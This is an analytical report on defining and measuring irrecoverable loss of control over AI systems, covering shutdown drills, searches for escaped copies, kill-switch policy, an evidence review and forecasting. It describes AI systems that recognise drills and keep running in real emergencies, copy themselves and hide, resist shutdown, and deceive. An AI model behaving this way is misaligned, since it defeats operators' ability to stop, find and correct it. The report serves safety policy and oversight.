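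The most serious limitation is that the 1% applies only to conditions like those in the drills. American hospitals test their emergency generators every month, but tests in dry conditions don't show whether the equipment will work in a flood. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Bellevue Hospital's generators were safe on the thirteenth floor, but the pumps that supplied their fuel were in the basement, which flooded. Staff carried fuel up the stairs by hand, and the hospital eventually had to evacuate its patients.

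Suppose the drills resemble 95% of real emergencies, and nobody has drilled the other 5%. The failure rate is at most 1% in the drilled conditions but could be anything up to 100% in the rest. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%, and more drills of the same kind could never bring that limit below 5%. The operator would do better to run its next 30 drills in the undrilled conditions.

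### Why nobody can drill a year

If a definition gives the operator 72 hours to regain control, a drill needs to last at most three days to show whether the operator succeeds. With a one-year limit, a drill in which the operator regains control within an hour still shows that control was recoverable in that exercise. But if the operator gives up after three days, it can't know whether it would have succeeded within the year, and nobody would leave a dangerous system out of control for a year to find out. Running 300 year-long drills one after another would take three centuries, and running them at the same time would mean having 300 systems out of control.

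Operators could practice part of a long search instead. Someone could hide 40 harmless dummy programs on rented machines around the world and ask the response team to find them. If the team finds 36 in nine days, it has learned a good deal about the easy hiding places. But whether a real search would take 200 days or never end depends on programs as hard to find as the four it missed, and a nine-day exercise is too short to show how long those would take to find.

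The dummies are still useful for estimating how much the team overlooks. Software testers have long used a similar method, planting known errors in a program to see what share the reviewers catch. If the team finds 30 of the 40 dummies and also finds 12 unauthorised copies of the real system, it is probably catching about three quarters of what is there. That suggests about 16 real copies, four of them still missing. The estimate will be too low if the real copies are better hidden than the dummies, which seems likely for copies that are trying to hide.

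### Shutoffs that somebody has verified

Officials in Britain and California took up the subject within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. On 20 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents, which it intends to replace with formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by cutting an agent's network access or its connection to the model. They should also name the people responsible for each agent and monitor it in real time.

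Professional Security reports that the NCSC also wants organisations whose agents deal with outside systems to make it as easy as possible for others to trace the agents' activity to its source. This would have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew that an AI system was attacking it but not whose system it was. A victim that can identify the operator at once can more quickly alert the person able to halt the agents.

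As both publications describe it, the advice covers having a way to halt a system but not testing it. California is considering a requirement that would include testing. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to assess several possible changes to the law. One was a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the idea comes from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Five days after the order, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced the people who would help.

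The order doesn't require anyone to build a kill switch. It also relies on verifiers that the state hasn't certified yet, and the same agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for them. But continuing verification is the right idea, because the results of a drill no longer apply once the developer changes the model.

Inspectors could interpret "efficacy" differently, with one verifying a switch after watching it work once and another wanting 300 successes. For inspectors to apply the rule consistently, it has to state the time allowed, the success rate, the confidence level and the conditions. For example, it might require the switch to stop every copy within ten minutes in at least 99% of attempts, with 95% confidence, under each of five listed conditions. That would take about 1,500 successful drills, which is feasible for a switch that interrupts a chatbot for a minute but not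 for one that shuts down a payment system.

The order also told the agency to consider adding a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those of last summer, to the list that AI companies must report. Over time, such reports would show how often losses of control begin, which drills can't measure.

### When the system recognises a drill

Estimating a system's failure rate in emergencies from drills assumes that it behaves the same way in both. A system that could tell them apart might stop for every drill and keep running in a real emergency. If it detects nine drills in ten and always stops for those, only about 30 of the 300 drills test anything, and the upper limit on its failure rate in a real emergency rises from about 1% to about 10%. If it detects all of them, the 300 successes are no evidence that it would stop in an emergency. The operator doesn't know how many drills the system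 detects, so it can't correct the limit.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) evaluated the evidence for this and seven other properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They selected 19 studies from 2024 and 2025. Three of the six authors scored each study on whether it measures the property it claims to measure (construct validity), whether it covers all of that property (content validity), and whether its findings would hold in real use (external validity). They settled disagreements by majority vote.

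Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A study with any "insufficient" score counted as speculative. A study with mostly "proceed with caution" scores made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the study's findings.

| Property | What it means | Studies | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and acts on its own | 3 | Weakly plausible |
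| Autonomous replication | Copies itself and keeps the copies running | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its training scores it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible |
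| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Induces false beliefs to get what it wants | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Some studies appear in more than one row, and none scored "reasonable" on external validity. Overall, Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible". They say this describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it doesn't mean the risk is small.

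The "weakly implausible" verdict on situational awareness, which includes the ability to tell a test from real use, shouldn't reassure anyone who runs drills much. This was the only property whose verdict changed direction with the strictness of the scoring, from "highly implausible" under strict scoring to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. When a study does find awareness, it is hard to show that the model worked out that it was in a test, because it may remember the test from its training data. The newest models in the studies date from mid-2025.

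The other rows concern whether people could regain control. One study of self-preservation tested 16 models in staged crises and found that they sometimes resisted shutdown. But harmful action was the only way for a model to achieve its goal in these scenarios, so the models may have been treating them as puzzles to solve. Of the two studies on replication, one found signs that models had the ability and the other found that they fell short. Neither showed a model completing the whole process of obtaining resources, avoiding detection and expanding without human help.

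None of this gives a figure for f. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, whether or not they can regain control. They don't combine the eight judgments into one estimate because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact. The eight properties also describe only the AI system, while recovery depends on what people can do as well. For example, people may be able to regain control of a system with all eight properties if every copy is in one building and staff can cut the power. They may be unable to regain control if a country can't do without the system, even if it has none of the properties.

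So it is safer to judge recoverability by responses that would work even if the system had all eight properties. Researchers on "AI control" already work this way. In *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a model was trying to sneak flaws into computer code, had a team of people devise the model's best strategy, and measured how often the safeguards caught it. In a shutdown drill, specialists could play the part of a system that doesn't want to stop. They would try as hard as they could even though they knew it was a drill, so it wouldn't matter that they recognized it as one. But people may think of fewer ways to avoid shutdown than a very capable system would.

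Better experiments may not close the gap. Uuk and colleagues suspect that experiments on the most dangerous properties cannot have high external validity, because responsible researchers won't let a system copy itself across the real internet as a test. Drills for escaped copies have the same limit.

### Pricing a recovery in advance

Applying a resource-bounded definition requires estimating the cost of a response that nobody has carried out, and how likely that cost is to stay within the limit. Suppose planners expect a search for escaped copies to cost $80 million on average, with a 30% chance that it will cost more than $100 million. If B is $100 million and p is 90%, control is irrecoverable by that route even though the average cost is within the budget, because the chance of staying within it is only 70%.

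Planners tend to underestimate costs, and an operator that wants its system to count as recoverable has an incentive to do so. Buying the response in advance is one way to get a firmer figure. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required tanker owners to secure, by contract or other approved means, the people and equipment to deal with a worst-case spill. Part of the clean-up cost is therefore documented before a spill happens.

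An AI operator could pay hosting companies to be ready to search their machines within a day of a request. If 200 companies agreed to search for $50,000 each, one full search would cost $10 million, and two auditors who read the contracts would agree on the figure. The contracts would also make calling all 200 companies an available response rather than just an idea. They wouldn't cover machines whose owners hadn't signed, so the cost of searching those would still be a guess.

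### Hazard analysis and warning indicators

Hazard analysis looks for ways a response could fail before it does. In STPA, the method from safety engineering that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, analysts first list the losses and hazards that they want to avoid, then draw the control structure, and then examine each control action for four kinds of fault. Finally, they work out what could cause each fault. Applied to the network cut in the running example, the four faults might be:

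- Nobody makes the cut, because the alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at night.
- Somebody makes the cut when it does harm, while a hospital is using the same connection.
- The cut comes too late, after the 40 copies have left.
- The cut ends too soon, because staff restore the connection before checking every machine.

This is useful for a counterfactual definition because it tests a response that nobody has tried. It might also show that one fault would defeat two responses that look separate.

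Putting probabilities into the analysis turns it into a prediction. Suppose a site's operators expect one escape attempt every ten years, the network cut fails 5% of the time and the search that follows fails 40% of the time. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of an irrecoverable loss is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.2%. But if a single stolen administrator password would lock staff out of everything, the search would fail whenever the cut failed, and the chance would rise to 0.5%. Operators can estimate the cut's failure rate from drills and get a rough idea of the search's failure rate by using dummy programs. Their estimate of how often escape attempts happen is close to a guess, because they have few escapes to learn from.

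Warning indicators are signs that an estimate has gone out of date. Some describe the system, such as the outside connections and unexplained copies that Bollinger and colleagues list. Others describe the operator: when it last passed a full drill, how many people on duty know how to carry out the halt, and how much a day's outage would cost its customers.

An indicator by itself rarely justifies declaring a loss, because false alarms outnumber real cases when the event is rare. Suppose one system in 1,000 has undisclosed copies outside the operator's reach, and an unexplained connection shows up in 90% of those cases and in 5% of all others. Among 10,000 systems, the indicator would flag nine of the ten real cases and about 500 harmless ones. A flagged system would therefore have less than a 2% chance of being a real case, which is enough to justify a drill but far too little to declare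 a loss.

### How forecasters define an AI catastrophe

People who forecast AI catastrophes must define them in advance, and they have mostly avoided the word "control". On Metaculus, a forecasting website, one long-running question is whether the world's population will "decrease by at least 10% during any period of 5 years" before 2100. A companion question is whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to a failure of AI.

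The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar threshold in a 2022 tournament, defining an AI catastrophe as one that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at about 2%. Both groups were estimating the same event, so the gap reflects a real disagreement about how likely it is.

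A death toll is easy to agree on, but it is a poor substitute for irrecoverable loss of control. It leaves out a system that nobody can stop but that has killed nobody. It may also include a pandemic that terrorists engineered with the help of a perfectly obedient AI system. The question can exclude misuse, but then somebody has to establish the cause. Forecasters also cannot be rewarded after the event for correctly predicting human extinction. The tournament's organisers got round this partly by rewarding participants for predicting the other group's answers, which tests how well people understand their opponents but not who is right about AI.

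A forecasting question about irrecoverable loss would need to name a record that will exist on a certain date. One such question is whether a named public register will show, by 31 December 2029, a loss in which an independent auditor found a copy of the system running outside its operator's reach more than 365 days after the order to stop. Forecasters would know what counted, and their forecasts could be scored, but the question would miss every undetected loss and any loss that began in 2029.

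A forecasting question is harder to write for a counterfactual definition, because when the question resolves in 2029, someone has to decide what would have happened under responses that nobody tried. The best available method is to name a panel in advance and publish the rules it will follow. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's verdict, so some would reasonably spend more time studying its members than studying AI.

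### The three kinds compared

| | Time-bounded | Resource-bounded | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | High, from a dated log | Medium, because spending is on record but the cost of finishing is not | Low, because logs don't record untried responses |
| Delay before a verdict | The whole of T | Short if a good estimate exists | None in principle, weeks or months for an inquiry |
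| Agreement between observers | High, once the rules for starting and stopping the clock are set | Medium, because estimates differ | Low, unless the responses and p are set in advance |
| Ease of manipulation | Report late, or claim recovery early | Inflate or shrink an estimate | Leave responses off the list, or add hopeless ones |
| Use in advance | Drills if T is short, and the best basis for forecasts | Priced plans and contracts | The best fit for drills and hazard analysis, poor for forecasts |

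The ratings for agreement are judgments, because nobody seems to have tested any of these definitions on real observers. A simple test would be to give pairs of officials the same 50 case files and see how often their verdicts match. But if each official marked 5% of the cases as irrecoverable at random, the two would still agree on 90.5% of them on average, nearly always because both said no. At that rate, 92% agreement would be hardly better than chance.

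Some kinds of manipulation are also easier to catch than others. An operator that claims an early recovery risks exposure when somebody finds a running copy. An operator that exaggerates the cost of a search and then doesn't search leaves very little evidence. Under the counterfactual definition, the easiest manipulation is to deliberately overlook possibilities, which is hard to distinguish from honest incompetence.

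### A provisional count and a final one

Since no kind of definition does well on every row, a register could combine several kinds. The simplest combination uses two time limits. A loss that lasts more than 72 hours goes on the register as provisionally irrecoverable. If the operator regains control within a year, the entry becomes "withdrawn". Otherwise it becomes "confirmed".

English law handles missing people in a similar way. Under the Presumption of Death Act 2013, a court declares a missing person dead if it is satisfied from the evidence that they have died, or if nobody has known them to be alive for at least seven years. A court can revoke the declaration if the person turns up.

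Here is how several rules would apply to the running example, in which spending passes $100 million on about day 47 and the last copy stops on day 200.

| Rule | Day 3 | Day 50 | Day 200 | Final record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 72 hours | Counted | Counted | Counted | Irrecoverable |
| More than one year | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Recoverable |
| More than 72 hours and more than $100 million | Not counted | Counted | Counted | Irrecoverable |
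| Provisional at 72 hours, confirmed at one year | Provisional | Provisional | Withdrawn | Recoverable, after 197 days on the provisional list |

The last rule works best in this case because officials hear about the loss on day 3, when a government might still help, and the final record is correct. Requiring both a time and a cost works worst because it misses the loss when help would be cheapest, then permanently records it as irrecoverable even though it turned out not to be.

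The provisional list would consist almost entirely of losses that end. In the earlier example of 10,000 losses, of which 100 never end and another 100 are stubborn, 7,459 would reach the provisional list and 116 would still be open after a year, so more than 98% of the entries would be withdrawn. Reporting the provisional figure as the number of irrecoverable losses would overstate that number more than sixtyfold, so the register should probably call those entries "open".

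Withdrawn entries should stay visible, with both dates, so that observers who look at different times can see why their totals differ. An operator might try to avoid confirmation by stopping every copy for a day or two just before the year ends. Control must last 14 days to count as regained, which would prevent this if an inspector checks.

The register could follow the other half of the missing-persons rule and let an independent panel confirm a loss before the year is up if it finds that no available response has the required chance of success. This applies the counterfactual definition when it is most useful, because the panel has a real case and its records to examine. The panel should also have to list the responses it considered, so that anyone who thinks of another can ask it to reconsider.

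In the running example, the panel should decline on day 10 to confirm the loss as irrecoverable. The search for the last four copies is under way, and control is recoverable if the search has a 90% chance of succeeding within the year. If the panel put the chance at 50%, it would confirm the loss, and the operator would prove it wrong 190 days later. Either verdict could be reasonable given what is known on day 10, so an early confirmation also needs a way to be revoked.
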